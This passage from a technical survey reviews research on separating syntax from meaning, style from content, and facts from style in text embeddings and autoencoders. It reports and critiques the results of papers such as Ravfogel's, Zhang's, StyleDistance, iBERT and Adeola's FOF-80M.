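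To make the pairs, they took 150,000 sentences from Wikipedia and used BERT to generate six variants of each. They masked one content word at a time, from left to right, and replaced it with one of BERT's 30 most likely predictions that had the same part of speech. Most function words, such as "the" and "when", stayed in place. One group contains both "When a train ticket is purchased, a contract is established" and "When a winning bid is announced, a winner is created".

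They then trained a single linear map f, which reduces ELMo's 2,048 numbers per word to 75. The training compares pairs of words. If a₁ and a₂ are the representations of two words in one sentence, the anchor is A = f(a₁) − f(a₂). The positive example P is the same difference for the words in the same two positions in another sentence of the group. The negative example N comes from a different group and is the closest one to the anchor in a batch of 500. The triplet loss is

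exp(d(A, P)) / [exp(d(A, P)) + exp(d(A, N))]

where d is the cosine distance. This is a contrastive loss with a single negative example. The hardest negatives tend to share vocabulary with the anchor, so the map has to discard word identity to tell them apart.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the map on 400,000 words from ordinary sentences by finding each word's nearest neighbour. The neighbour was the same word 74% of the time before mapping and 28% of the time after it. The share of neighbours with the same grammatical relation, such as subject or object, rose from 58% to 70%. The share with the same full path to the top of the parse tree rose from 17% to 25%.

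Part of ELMo's original score came from vocabulary, because many words usually play the same role. For the parts of speech with the most varied roles, the original vectors gave the right relation 51% of the time and the transformed ones 67%. When the researchers trained the same kind of map on an ELMo with random weights, it reached 46% on the full set, so the map mostly exposed structure that ELMo had learned. A linear map was enough to expose this structure, but it discards most of the dimensions, so it is not invertible like the maps that Saha and colleagues use.

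The 75 numbers were also useful for parsing. With only 50 labelled training sentences, a parser using them did better than one using the full ELMo vectors. A third parser learned its own 75-number compression from the labelled trees. With 200 sentences, it had caught up with the first parser at linking words to each other but was still worse at naming the links.

It is hard to say how much word meaning the 28% figure represents, since two uses of the same word can also be a good structural match. The method also produces no meaning vector, so it does not test whether syntax leaks into one, which was the larger leak in Chen's model.

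Another limit, which Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge, is that BERT may swap verbs that relate differently to their subjects. "She seems to win" and "She wants to win" have the same word classes, but "she" is the one doing the wanting, while "seems" has no such participant. When BERT swaps such verbs, the loss trains the map to ignore this difference.

### Masks over a frozen model

Zhang, van de Meent and Wallace (2021), in *Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers*, left BERT's weights unchanged and trained two binary masks over its last six layers, one for syntax and one for meaning. Running a sentence through BERT once with each mask gives the two vectors. In one version the masks switch off individual weights, and in the other they switch off hidden activations.

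Each training example has three sentences. The sentence x₁ matches x₀ in property a only, and x₂ matches x₀ in property b only. For property a, the loss is

max(‖z₀ − z₁‖ − ‖z₀ − z₂‖ + 2, 0)

where the z vectors come from the mask for a. The loss for b exchanges the roles of x₁ and x₂. A further term counts the entries that both masks keep, which pushes the two towards different parts of the network. A mask entry is either 0 or 1, so ordinary gradient descent cannot adjust it. Zhang and colleagues trained a continuous number for each entry, rounded it when running the model, and applied the gradient to the unrounded number.

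For syntax and meaning, each triplet contained a sentence x₀, a paraphrase x₁ made by translating x₀ into Czech and back, and a sentence x₂ that kept the function words of x₀ but had its content words replaced by BERT. The syntax vectors did better than ordinary BERT vectors at predicting the depth of a sentence's parse tree and its main constituents, but considerably worse at detecting particular words and matching human ratings of similarity in meaning. They also outperformed a version of Chen's autoencoder built on BERT and a BERT model with all its weights trained on the same triplets.

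The paper measures leakage on two other pairs of properties. The first pair is the sentiment and genre of film reviews, and the task is to classify sentiment without encoding genre. In the training data, 85% of the reviews were either positive reviews of dramas or negative reviews of horror films. In the test data, all four combinations were equally common, so a probe for genre could not succeed by detecting sentiment. The second pair is the toxicity of tweets and the race of their authors, which was used as a proxy for dialect. Guessing would score about 50% in every column.

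| Method | Sentiment accuracy (%) | Genre leakage (%) | Toxicity accuracy (%) | Race leakage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with all weights trained | 87.5 | 85.5 | 70.4 | 93.0 |
| Adversarial training | 86.8 | 80.3 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| Autoencoder on BERT | 67.5 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 90.0 |
| Masked weights | 88.0 | 72.0 | 70.4 | 59.8 |
| Masked activations | 88.0 | 79.0 | 71.4 | 63.5 |

In adversarial training, a second classifier tries to predict the unwanted property while the encoder learns to make it fail. The masks matched this method's accuracy on the main task and leaked less of the unwanted property, but a probe still recovered the genre from the best masked vectors 72% of the time, well above chance. The autoencoder leaked less about genre than the masks did, but scored 20 points lower on sentiment.

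Zhang and colleagues interpret the masks as uncovering subnetworks that BERT already contains. The meaning subnetworks still performed well on meaning and poorly on syntax after the researchers pruned most of BERT's weights. But choosing which of millions of weights to keep is a powerful form of training, so it could create a separation instead of finding one. Learning masks in the same way for a BERT with random weights would help distinguish these possibilities, as the random ELMo did for Ravfogel's map.

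### Separating with less supervision

All three methods need matched sentences. Li, Fei and colleagues (2021), in *A Deep Decomposable Model for Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in Sentence Representation*, call their autoencoder, DecVAE, unsupervised because it uses no parser, but they train it with Chen's three losses and therefore with paraphrase pairs. What they add is an attention layer and a penalty on total correlation:

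TC(z) = KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ᵢ q(zᵢ))

This measures how much the distribution of the whole vector differs from the one it would have if its components were independent. It is zero only when the components are independent.

DecVAE improved on Chen's model in most respects. With LSTMs, the syntax vector's meaning score fell from 11.5 in Li's own run of Chen's model to 8.1 in DecVAE, and its parse score rose from 38.8 to 41.5. The meaning vector's parse score fell from 25.3 to 23.2, so this time the model did remove some syntax from it. The meaning vector's meaning score barely changed, from 72.8 to 72.2.

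Li and colleagues credit the penalty, but their comparison does not isolate its effect. Their model also has a new attention layer, and they report sampling 50 million paraphrase pairs, a hundred times as many as Chen. They also applied the penalty mainly to the syntax vector, where it discourages dependence among that vector's components. The penalty has no term for dependence between the syntax and meaning vectors, so any effect on leakage between them must be indirect.

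An architecture can also favour one division of information over another. In *Disentangling semantics in language through VAEs and a certain architectural choice*, Felhi, Le Roux and Seddah (2020) trained an autoencoder on 90,000 short, simple sentences without labels or sentence pairs. The model encodes each sentence as 48 small vectors, and its decoder attends to them as a translation model attends to the words of a source sentence. The researchers replaced one vector at a time with a random sample and parsed the resulting sentence to see what had changed.

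Four of the vectors had recognisable roles. Replacing one changed the subject, turning "a girl is holding a ball" into "a man is holding a ball", and replacing another changed the object, giving "a girl is holding a bicycle". A third mainly affected objects of prepositions. The fourth changed the verb, but often changed the object too, as in "a girl is riding a bike down the sidewalk". Felhi and colleagues had separated the parts of a sentence's content by grammatical role, but they found no vector that controlled its structure without affecting its content.

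Felhi (2023), in *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention*, developed this approach into a model called ADVAE and then changed the decoder to obtain a syntax vector. In attention, the decoder compares a query with a set of keys, and each match determines how much of the corresponding value enters the result:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

QKVAE computes its attention keys from one latent variable and its values from another. The values supply the content, and the keys affect which piece of it the decoder uses at each point. Changing the keys while keeping the values can turn an active sentence into a passive one. Changing the keys can also drop a piece of content, so the keys partly control what the sentence says as well as its structure.

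Felhi tested QKVAE by combining the syntax of one sentence with the meaning of another. QKVAE was competitive with earlier supervised models and did as well as one that had used 50,000 annotated samples. The impossibility theorem does not rule out this result, because QKVAE's design assumes that a sentence consists of reusable pieces of content and an arrangement of them. The result suggests that this assumption can replace a moderate amount of annotation, at least for English sentences of the kind Felhi used.

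### The autoencoder approach in 2026

Zhang's thesis, *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026), applied the two-vector design to Optimus, an autoencoder with BERT as its encoder and GPT-2 as its decoder. BERT produces the meaning vector, and a second encoder computes the syntax vector from the sentence's parse tree. The decoder combines syntax with its queries and meaning with its keys and values, whereas QKVAE puts syntax in the keys.

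Most of the text consists of simple scientific statements, such as "animals require food to survive". Zhang measured leakage by training a linear classifier to predict the depth of the parse tree from each vector. With the thesis's most developed encoder, accuracy was 51% from the syntax vector and 38% from the meaning vector. In an earlier design, where both vectors came from BERT and an LSTM had to rebuild the parse tree from the syntax vector, both figures were 40%. The new encoder therefore improved the syntax vector but removed very little depth information from the meaning vector, as in Chen's model. One likely reason is that BERT still receives the complete sentence. On mathematical expressions, whose structure is more regular, the figures were 98% and 57%.

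The separation initially made reconstruction worse. On BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences that runs from 0 to 1, plain Optimus scored 0.35 and the version with this syntax encoder scored 0.17. Sending the two vectors to different parts of the attention mechanism raised the score to 0.65. Zhang's explanation is that a single vector uses too much of its capacity for common templates. Plain Optimus reconstructed "a bee is a kind of living thing" as "a frog is a kind of amphibian", keeping the template but changing the specific words. With a separate encoder for structure, the meaning vector had more capacity for those words.

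The size of this benefit is uncertain. The next chapter of the thesis lists a BLEU score of 0.68 on the scientific statements for a pretrained Optimus of the same size, and repeats the earlier scores for four other baselines. If the two chapters used the same test, a well-trained model with one vector reconstructs these sentences about as well as the model with two.

A test on new variable names was more discouraging. A model that cleanly separates structure from content should be able to keep a formula's structure while inserting a variable it had not seen in that position. Every model compared, with one vector or two, scored 0.00 for exact reconstruction, though partial matches were more common. The failure may come from the decoder's difficulty with unfamiliar symbols as much as from the vectors.

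Zhang did gain some control over the generated text. Moving the meaning vector at random while holding the syntax vector fixed changed the parse tree less than the same movement did in plain Optimus. But the thesis concludes that steering the decoder through the geometry of a sentence vector remains difficult. The next chapter uses a separate discrete code for each token, partly because compressing a whole sentence into one vector inevitably loses information.

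### Small encoders and simple syntax

These experiments used much smaller models than those in general use today. Chen's vectors have 50 dimensions and Ravfogel's have 75, and Zhang's 2026 thesis still uses BERT and GPT-2 for its work on syntax. Small vectors may encourage separation, because each has little room for information that the other already supplies. This effect would be weaker in a model with thousands of dimensions per token.

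The syntax in these studies is also simple. Ravfogel's method and the masks learn from sentences that share their function words, so a vector could match many of the pairs by recording only those words and the sentence's length. Tree depth is an even cruder measure. "The dog that chased the cat ran" and "The dog that the cat chased ran" can have trees of the same depth, although the dog does the chasing in the first and the cat does in the second. Zhang, van de Meent and Wallace call their own division of tasks into semantic and syntactic very simplified.

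The systems that produce text generate it from a sentence vector that the researchers designed and trained for the purpose. Even the GPT-2 in the 2026 thesis rebuilds a sentence from two such vectors, which an ordinary language model does not have. Researchers have since applied the idea of matched sentence pairs to large ordinary language models (see "Syntax and meaning inside ordinary language models").

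## Text embeddings that separate style from content and facts

A text embedding is a single vector for a whole text. Search engines and many other programs compare texts by the distance between their embeddings, but two texts can be close because they make the same claims, cover the same topic, use the same words or have the same tone. Researchers have tried to train embeddings that capture only one of these similarities. A style embedding would help show whether two documents have the same author, and an embedding for facts would help check that a rewritten text still makes the same claims.

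### Adversarial training

Early methods used adversarial training to remove an unwanted property z from the representation. The encoder h turns a text x into a vector, and a classifier c predicts the task label y from it. A second classifier, the adversary, minimises its error at predicting z, L(adv(h(x)), z), while the encoder and the task classifier minimise

L(c(h(x)), y) − L(adv(h(x)), z)

The minus sign means that the encoder's loss falls when the adversary does badly. In practice, a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary allows both to be trained at once. It passes the vector forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. Each step that improves the adversary therefore also changes the encoder in a way that makes the adversary's task harder.

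If the adversary can do no better than guess, the property seems to be gone, and some researchers had reported only the adversary's accuracy. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) used tweets to test whether it really was. They trained an encoder to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative while hiding the author's race. The race labels were estimated automatically from location and wording, so they are close to labels for dialect, which is part of style. Half the tweets came from each group, so guessing would score 50%.

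After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, with the same design as the adversary and on the same tweets. The attacker scored 56.0%, compared with the adversary's 49.0%. On tweets that the encoder had never seen, an attacker scored 59.7%. Without adversarial training, an attacker scored 64.5%, so the method removed some of the information, but the attacker that scored 56.0% still had about two-fifths of the original advantage over guessing.

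A likely reason is that the encoder keeps changing while the adversary trains. The encoder only has to make the current adversary fail, which it can do by storing the information in a form that this adversary has not yet learned to decode. The attacker trains on a fixed encoder, so it can learn that form.

Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Elazar and Goldberg tried wider adversaries, larger values of λ and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the model could not learn its main task. When race was correlated with sentiment in the training tweets, the attacker still reached 58.6% accuracy against the best of these defences. Most of the attackers correctly classified tweets such as "Going over Bae house", whose grammar and vocabulary both indicate a dialect.

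*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-wrote, qualified part of this result. The study repeated the experiments on gender and age, but not on race, for which the signal was stronger. It then applied the attackers to text from other sources. Without adversarial training, an attacker identified the author's age group 68% of the time in the original collection of tweets, but only 50% to 51% of the time in blogs, hotel reviews and other social media. It had mostly learned patterns specific to the original collection. After adversarial training, the attackers were also close to chance on most of the new text. A sound test for leakage therefore needs text from new sources as well as a newly trained classifier.

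Linear erasure, a later method, guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the erased information, but this guarantee does not extend to nonlinear classifiers (see "What theory says can be separated, and from what data"). Adversarial training does not provide even the linear guarantee.

### An objective based on mutual information

Other researchers penalised the overlap between two vectors directly. Mutual information, I(a; b), measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and it is zero when the two are independent. Cheng, Min and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, encode each sentence x as a style vector s of 32 numbers and a content vector c of 512. If y is the sentence's style label, training minimises

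I(s; c) − I(c; x) − I(s; y)

None of these terms is easy to compute, so a small network stands in for each one.

- **I(s; c)** is the overlap between the two vectors. A network learns to predict the style vector from the content vector, and the encoder pays a penalty of log p(sⱼ | cⱼ) − log p(sⱼ | cₖ), where cₖ comes from a randomly chosen sentence. The penalty averages zero if a sentence's own content vector predicts its style no better than any other.
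- **I(c; x)** is the information about the sentence in the content vector. A decoder tries to rebuild the sentence from c alone, and the encoder gains when it succeeds.
- **I(s; y)** is the information about the label in the style vector. A classifier tries to predict y from s.

The label term gives the two vectors different roles. If I(s; x) replaced it, the objective would treat s and c alike, and the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues would apply.

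Even with the label, the exact objective does not penalise a content vector that copies the style. Suppose each sentence carries 10 bits of content and 1 independent bit of style, which s records. If c holds only the content, the objective is 0 − 10 − 1 = −11. If c also holds the style bit, the objective is 1 − 11 − 1 = −11, because the extra bit of overlap with s cancels the extra bit of information about the sentence. These terms cancel whenever the encoder computes s and c from x separately, since then I(c; x) = I(c; s) + I(c; x | s). Cheng and colleagues derive the objective from an inequality and state that the inequality becomes an equality only when s and c are independent, but it also becomes one when c is a complete copy of x.

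The rest of the training probably breaks this tie, because the model is also a variational autoencoder. This limits the information in each vector, so storing the style twice uses up capacity. The overlap term still matters, because without it the I(c; x) term would reward copying the style into c.

Cheng and colleagues tested the terms on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other services, treating positive or negative sentiment as the style. They gave the decoder the content vector of one review and the style vector of another, and measured how often the result had the intended sentiment and how much of the original wording it kept.

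| Training | Intended sentiment (%) | Overlap with original (self-BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder only | 52.1 | 20.8 |
| With I(s; y) | 86.1 | 16.4 |
| With I(c; x) | 50.2 | 36.3 |
| With I(s; y) and I(c; x) | 79.1 | 27.5 |
| With all three terms | 85.7 | 35.2 |

Each of the two information terms improved one score but lowered the other, and the overlap term recovered most of both scores. It also reduced the average difference between the content vectors of positive and negative reviews from 0.217 to 0.063. But the researchers measured leakage only by such differences and did not train a fresh classifier on the content vectors. The network that estimates I(s; c) also trains alongside the encoder, as an adversary does.

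In *Multi-type Disentanglement without Adversarial Training*, Sha and Lukasiewicz (2021) modeled the content vectors for each style label as a Gaussian distribution and pushed these distributions together. They then trained new linear classifiers to predict style from the content vectors. On Amazon product reviews, accuracy was 52.3% for sentiment, against 50.8% for guessing, and 64.4% for grammatical tense, against 52.3% for guessing. The paper describes accuracy on all its content vectors as comparable to a random guess, but this is not true for tense.

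Sentiment is also a poor example of style because it is part of a text's meaning. Cheng's model reverses the meaning when it turns "I enjoy it thoroughly!" into "I dislike it thoroughly". These experiments show only that a model can partly separate a labelled property from the rest of a text.

### Style embeddings from matched sentences

An encoder trained only to recognise style may still learn content, because content often predicts style. *Style or Content?* (2026) measured this by keeping the training task the same and varying how much content the different styles shared in the training data. When the styles shared no content, the classifiers' representations kept enough content to find a text's counterpart in another style more than 70% of the time. When the styles shared all their content, this figure fell below 10%, while accuracy on style stayed high.

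Natural text rarely provides the same content in several styles, so in earlier work, Anna Wegmann and colleagues (2022) used authorship as a substitute. They assumed that two posts by one author share a style. To keep the topic similar, they chose posts by different authors from the same online forum or conversation. But two posts in one forum can cover quite different topics, and one author may write about the same game in every forum.

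In *StyleDistance*, Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024) generated the matched sentences instead. They chose 40 style features, such as active voice, contractions, sarcasm, long words and emoji. For each feature, GPT-4 wrote 100 pairs of sentences as close as possible in meaning, one with the feature and one with less of it or none. Each prompt specified a topic drawn from web text, a length, a tense, a point of view and a sentence type, to keep the pairs varied. Graduate students agreed with the intended label 92% of the time.

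These pairs yield about 320,000 triplets. The anchor a and the positive example p share a feature but come from different pairs, so they differ in content. The negative example n lacks the feature, and in half the triplets it is a paraphrase of the anchor. For active voice, the anchor might be an active sentence about a designer handbag and the positive an active sentence about tropical diseases, while the negative is the handbag sentence in the passive. The loss is

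max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + 0.1)

The loss reaches zero only when the two active sentences are closer together than the two handbag sentences by at least 0.1. An encoder that represented only content would fail on every such triplet.

STEL-or-Content, which tests independence from content, has the same form but uses natural sentences. The encoder must match an anchor to a sentence with the same style and different content, rather than to a paraphrase of the anchor in another style. Guessing would score 0.50.

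| Encoder | Formality | Complexity | Numbers for letters | Contractions | Emoji | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, before style training | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Trained on authorship | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| StyleDistance, both kinds of data | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| StyleDistance, generated data only | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

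The generated pairs raised the average from 0.22 to 0.31, so these embeddings depend less on content than earlier ones, but content still outweighed style in 69% of the comparisons. Formality is the only feature on which any encoder did better than guessing. The untrained RoBERTa scored 0.90 when both candidate sentences had the same content and it only had to match styles, so it already contained plenty of information about style, and the difficulty was in making style count for more than content.

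Some of the improvement extended to features missing from the training data. When Patel and colleagues removed the tested features from the generated pairs, the average fell from 0.31 to 0.22. When they also removed related features, it fell to 0.18, which still preserved half of the original gain over RoBERTa. The score for contractions fell to almost zero in both cases. On older tests of whether two documents have the same author, where chance is 0.5, the version trained on both kinds of data scored 0.64 and the encoder trained on authorship scored 0.56.

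In *Challenging Assumptions in Learning Generic Text Style Embeddings*, Ostheimer, Kloft and Fellenz (2025) questioned the assumptions behind this kind of work that broad styles are combinations of small changes, so an encoder that learns the changes will also recognise the styles, and that contrasting different styles is a good way to learn them. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on sentences that illustrated 53 small changes and combinations of changes, then used a linear classifier to identify broad styles, such as formal writing, Shakespearean English and eight versions of the Bible.

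With the contrastive loss alone, the trained encoder beat the untrained one in only one of ten combinations of encoder and data set, even with the best way of choosing the sentences. For example, RoBERTa's accuracy on the Bible versions fell from 55.9% to 44.4%. Ordinary classification training worked better and raised that accuracy to 60.8%, but it lowered BERT's accuracy on three of the five data sets.

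Ostheimer and colleagues suggest that the contrastive loss may push different styles too far apart. Unlike the sentences in StyleDistance, theirs were not matched for content, so the encoder could have told many styles apart by topic. Some of the small changes, such as putting a sentence in the future tense, alter the meaning and have little to do with the broad styles. Their results are therefore evidence against contrasting whatever sentences are available, but not against contrasting carefully matched pairs.

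### Splitting an embedding into senses

StyleDistance produces one vector in which the 40 features remain mixed. Anand, Alshomary and McKeown (2026), in *iBERT*, changed the architecture so that the vector is a sum of parts that a user can inspect and remove. Their model gives every token in its vocabulary eight fixed vectors, called senses. The representation of token i is

oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ · cₗ(xⱼ)

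where cₗ(xⱼ) is sense l of the token at position j, and the weight αₗᵢⱼ, which is never negative, depends on the context. The context can only change how much of each sense enters the sum, and not the senses themselves. Averaging the token representations, with or without extra weight on the most active senses, gives the sentence embedding. Removing one sense means setting its weights to zero.

The researchers trained this model from scratch, first on web text and then on StyleDistance's triplets. The senses had no assigned meanings, unlike the labelled tone concepts in the language model Steerling-8B ("A large language model trained on labelled concepts"), but they specialised to some extent. One was most active for sarcasm, humour, metaphor and offensive language, and another for misspellings and missing capitals.

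Anand and colleagues tested whether a sense controlled its styles by removing the sense and measuring the distance between sentences with a feature and the average sentence without that feature. Removing the misspellings sense reduced this distance by 66% for its own features, and removing the sarcasm sense reduced it by 40%. Removing the weakest sense, which they associated with determiners and expressions of certainty, reduced it by only 7%.

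They report that the edits had little effect on other styles, but their averages understate the damage. When they removed the sense for emoji, conjunctions and personal pronouns, the mean distance for all other styles fell from 0.405 to 0.278 (31%). The paper gives the average change as 1.2%, presumably because it averages the percentage changes, so increases for some styles cancel decreases for others. The test also compares styles only with one another. It does not measure whether removing a sense changes the information about a sentence's meaning, so it provides no direct evidence that the senses separate style from content.

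The architecture did not make the model less dependent on good training data. On a test of telling styles from their opposites, it scored 92.8% after training on the matched triplets, compared with 91.5% for an ordinary BERT trained the same way. Both models had trained on 40 of the 45 styles in this test. After training only on authorship, the ordinary BERT scored 27.5% and the new model scored 7% to 8%. Anand and colleagues conclude that architecture alone is not enough to separate the properties.

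### Training an embedding on altered facts

In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) tried to build a text embedding that responds to facts and ignores style, the reverse of a style embedding. "Facts" here means the claims a text makes, whether or not they are true.

Adeola began with 83,689 passages, mostly of 50 to 500 words, from Wikipedia, scientific abstracts, everyday stories and logical reasoning questions. For each passage, a small model from Mistral wrote a longer version in a different style, meant to keep every fact, and a near-copy with one fact or logical relation changed. One passage describes charged particles moving outside a magnesium surface. The longer version pads this with phrases such as "in this highly detailed scientific work", and the near-copy changes only "magnesium" to "beryllium". Other near-copies changed numbers, reversed cause and effect or swapped the order of events.

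After cleaning, this produced 83,263 triplets, called FOF-Bench, of which 8,327 were for testing. Adeola used the training triplets to adjust every weight of F2LLM-v2-80M, an embedding model with 80 million parameters, and called the result FOF-80M. The model represents a text with 320 numbers taken from the last token's representation. Averaging all the tokens might have diluted a small factual change.

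Training uses the contrastive loss given in "What it means to separate syntax, meaning, facts and style", with the rewrite as the passage's partner and a temperature τ of 0.05. The comparison set contains the rewrites and near-copies of all passages in the batch. With 16 triplets in a batch, the model has to distinguish the passage's own rewrite from 31 other texts. The passage's own altered near-copy is the difficult one to reject, since the other thirty usually concern other subjects.

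With only that one competitor, the loss simplifies to log(1 + exp((n − p)/τ)), where p is the passage's similarity to the rewrite and n its similarity to the near-copy. The mean similarities on the test triplets show how much training changed it:

- **Before training**, p = 0.8269 and n = 0.9919. The difference n − p is 0.1650, which becomes 3.30 when divided by 0.05, and the loss is log(1 + e^3.30) ≈ 3.34.
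- **After training**, p = 0.9823 and n = 0.9495. The difference is −0.0328, which becomes −0.656, and the loss is log(1 + e^−0.656) ≈ 0.42.

If both texts were equally similar to the passage, the loss would be log 2, or about 0.69. The low temperature magnifies small differences in similarity, so a gap of only 0.033 brings the loss well below that.

On average, the rewrite ended up closer to the original than the altered copy did. But this was true in only 29.37% of triplets, up from 0.42% and still below the 50% expected from guessing. In most triplets, the trained model still placed the copy with the wrong fact closer to the original.

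Both results can be true because the margins, p − n, vary in size. Suppose seven of ten triplets have a margin of −0.01 and the other three have a margin of +0.13. The mean is (−0.07 + 0.39)/10 = +0.032, but only 30% of the margins are positive. In the real test, the positive margins must average at least 0.0329/0.2937, or about 0.11, to produce the reported mean. The model separates a minority of the triplets clearly and gets most of the rest wrong, probably by much smaller amounts.

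The loss of 0.42 is therefore too low to summarize the individual triplets. The near-copy is at least as close as the rewrite in 70.6% of them, and each of these has a loss of at least 0.69, so the average one-competitor loss must be at least 0.49 even if the model handles all the other triplets perfectly. Adeola also reports that 98.5% of the margins moved in the right direction. Training thus affected nearly every triplet, but a margin that moves from −0.165 to −0.01 counts as an improvement even though the near-copy is still closer than the rewrite.

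Adeola then compared the model with its untrained version on three other data sets. DiSC contains texts rewritten in several styles. SNLI contains pairs of sentences in which the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. SummEval contains 1,600 summaries of news articles with expert ratings.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| DiSC: mean similarity of one text in different styles | 0.7905 | 0.9559 |
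| DiSC: neighbours from the correct source text (%) | 98.84 | 88.36 |
| SNLI: accuracy with three classes (%) | 71.07 | 52.91 |
| SNLI: accuracy on entailment against contradiction (%) | 87.49 | 70.43 |
| SummEval: correlation with ratings of factual consistency | 0.206 | 0.020 |
| SummEval: correlation with ratings of relevance | 0.412 | 0.120 |

The first row overstates the gain in style invariance because almost all texts had similar embeddings after training. Even sentences that contradicted each other in SNLI rose from a mean similarity of 0.30 to 0.80. An encoder that gave every text the same vector would score a perfect 1 on this measure. The silhouette score is more informative because it also accounts for the distance to other texts, and it rose only from 0.684 to 0.715. The trained model was also worse at finding the other versions of a text in a large collection, which the original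 model had done almost perfectly.

Adeola attributes the losses on SNLI and SummEval to the difference between having the same facts and having only some of them. If someone in an orange shirt is reaching up, it follows that a person is reaching up, although the second statement omits the shirt. FOF-80M's training rewarded only complete rewrites, so the model tends to treat an omission as a difference. Experts gave full marks for consistency to a summary that left out some details of a football story, but the model's similarity score for it fell from 0.91 before training to 0.45 after.

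Omission may not explain the whole loss. The SNLI accuracies come from classifiers trained on both sentences' embeddings and the differences between them, so the classifiers could have adapted to a new scale of similarity or learned to tolerate missing details. Their accuracy at distinguishing entailment from contradiction still fell by about 17 points. Training the embedding model therefore made some information about meaning harder to recover and also changed what the similarity score measured.

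The model also relied heavily on names. One summary of an article about Liverpool Football Club mentioned the right players and manager but made false claims about one of them. Experts rated its consistency at 2 out of 5, yet its similarity to the article rose from 0.41 to 0.89 after training. Another summary reversed a player's attitude towards a transfer, and its similarity fell from 0.87 to 0.64. Adeola picked these examples from cases where the two models disagreed strongly, so they illustrate possible errors but not how common they are.

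### The missing combinations of style and facts

In FOF-Bench, every text with the right facts is a rewrite, with an average of 574 words, and every text with an altered fact is a near-copy, with an average of 116. Style and factual accuracy therefore change together, and two of the four possible combinations are missing:

| | Same facts | One altered fact |
|---|---|---|
| Original style | Missing | The negative |
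| New style | The positive | Missing |

Adeola acknowledges that the model could have used length or traces of machine writing as well as facts. The evidence on length is fairly reassuring, since the size of the margin in the test triplets had almost no correlation with how much longer the rewrite was (r = −0.02). The model did best on rewrites of 250 to 500 words (a 31.8% preference rate) and worst on those too long for it to read in full (22.9%). But these comparisons are all among rewrites, so they cannot be used to measure the effect of always comparing a rewrite with a near-copy.

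An encoder that recorded only style and length would give a passage and its near-copy identical vectors, because the two match in both, and so would always incorrectly rank the near-copy first. FOF-80M must have become more sensitive to the small edits. The mean cosine distance between a passage and its near-copy grew from 0.008 to 0.051, even though embeddings in general moved closer together.

That sensitivity may not be specific to facts. The model could have learned to react to any changed content word, and FOF-Bench would not detect this because the triplets contain no near-copies with a harmless edit, such as "large" changed to "big". Changing one detail also often makes a passage less plausible, so the model could have learned to push implausible texts away from all others. That would improve its score even if it did not compare the facts in two texts.

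It is also unclear how much FOF-80M improved at detecting factual differences, because the data include no rewrites with an altered fact. The rewrites moving closer accounted for 79% of the improvement in the mean margin, and the near-copies moving away accounted for 21%. Much of the training therefore taught the model to disregard the padded style of one text generator. A test in which both candidates were rewrites in that style, and only one had the wrong fact, would show how much the model's detection of factual differences had improved. The original model might score much higher than 0.42% on this test, because the near-copy's advantage in wording would be gone. People would also have to check the generated texts, which Adeola did not do, because training on a rewrite that accidentally changes a fact teaches the model to ignore that kind of change.

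*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) trains an encoder to judge whether answers to a question are factually equivalent, using wrong answers to the same question as negatives. These share the correct answer's topic but need not be near-copies of it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the untrained encoder's similarity scores reached 0.679. Training on equivalent answers alone lowered this to 0.650. Adding answers to other questions as negatives raised it to 0.705, and using wrong answers to the same question raised it to 0.759. Answers to different questions often differ in topic, so the encoder can separate them without learning which fact each one states.

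## Language models trained to learn grammar without facts

A language model normally learns grammar and facts from the same sentences. Researchers have tried to stop it from learning the facts, either by changing the training text or by storing the facts outside the model. A model without facts has none to remove, so it cannot show a double dissociation, as a model that holds facts and grammar in separate directions could. It can still show how much grammar is learnable without facts. If that were very little, no model could separate the two cleanly.

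### Training on grammatical nonsense

Winston and Kolter (2026), in *Learning syntax without semantics*, trained tiny language models on text that is grammatical but makes no sense, like Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". They made this text by replacing the content words in ordinary text while keeping its grammatical structure, using a form of constrained relexicalisation called SAMBAL.

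Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, use a simple recipe for text of this kind. Like Ravfogel, they swap only the content words, but they pick each replacement at random from words with the same fine-grained part-of-speech tag. These tags distinguish singular nouns from plural ones and past-tense verbs from present-tense ones. A sentence might change like this:

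- **Original:** The old sailor repaired the boats before the storm.
- **Nonsense:** The green theorem married the spoons before the cousin.

Replacing the content words preserves tense, plurals and the order of subject, verb and object, but a model can no longer learn that sailors repair boats. The replacements have to vary from one occurrence to the next, because if "sailor" always became "theorem", a model could learn the same associations under new names.

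Replacing a word with another that has the same tag can produce an ungrammatical sentence, such as "The green theorem slept the spoons". "Slept" has the same tag as "repaired" but takes no object. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023) describes a stricter method, which replaces a word only with one that occurs in the same syntactic context elsewhere in the corpus. Native speakers with linguistic training rated up to 87% of the resulting sentences as grammatical, compared with up to 38% for an older method that ignored this context.

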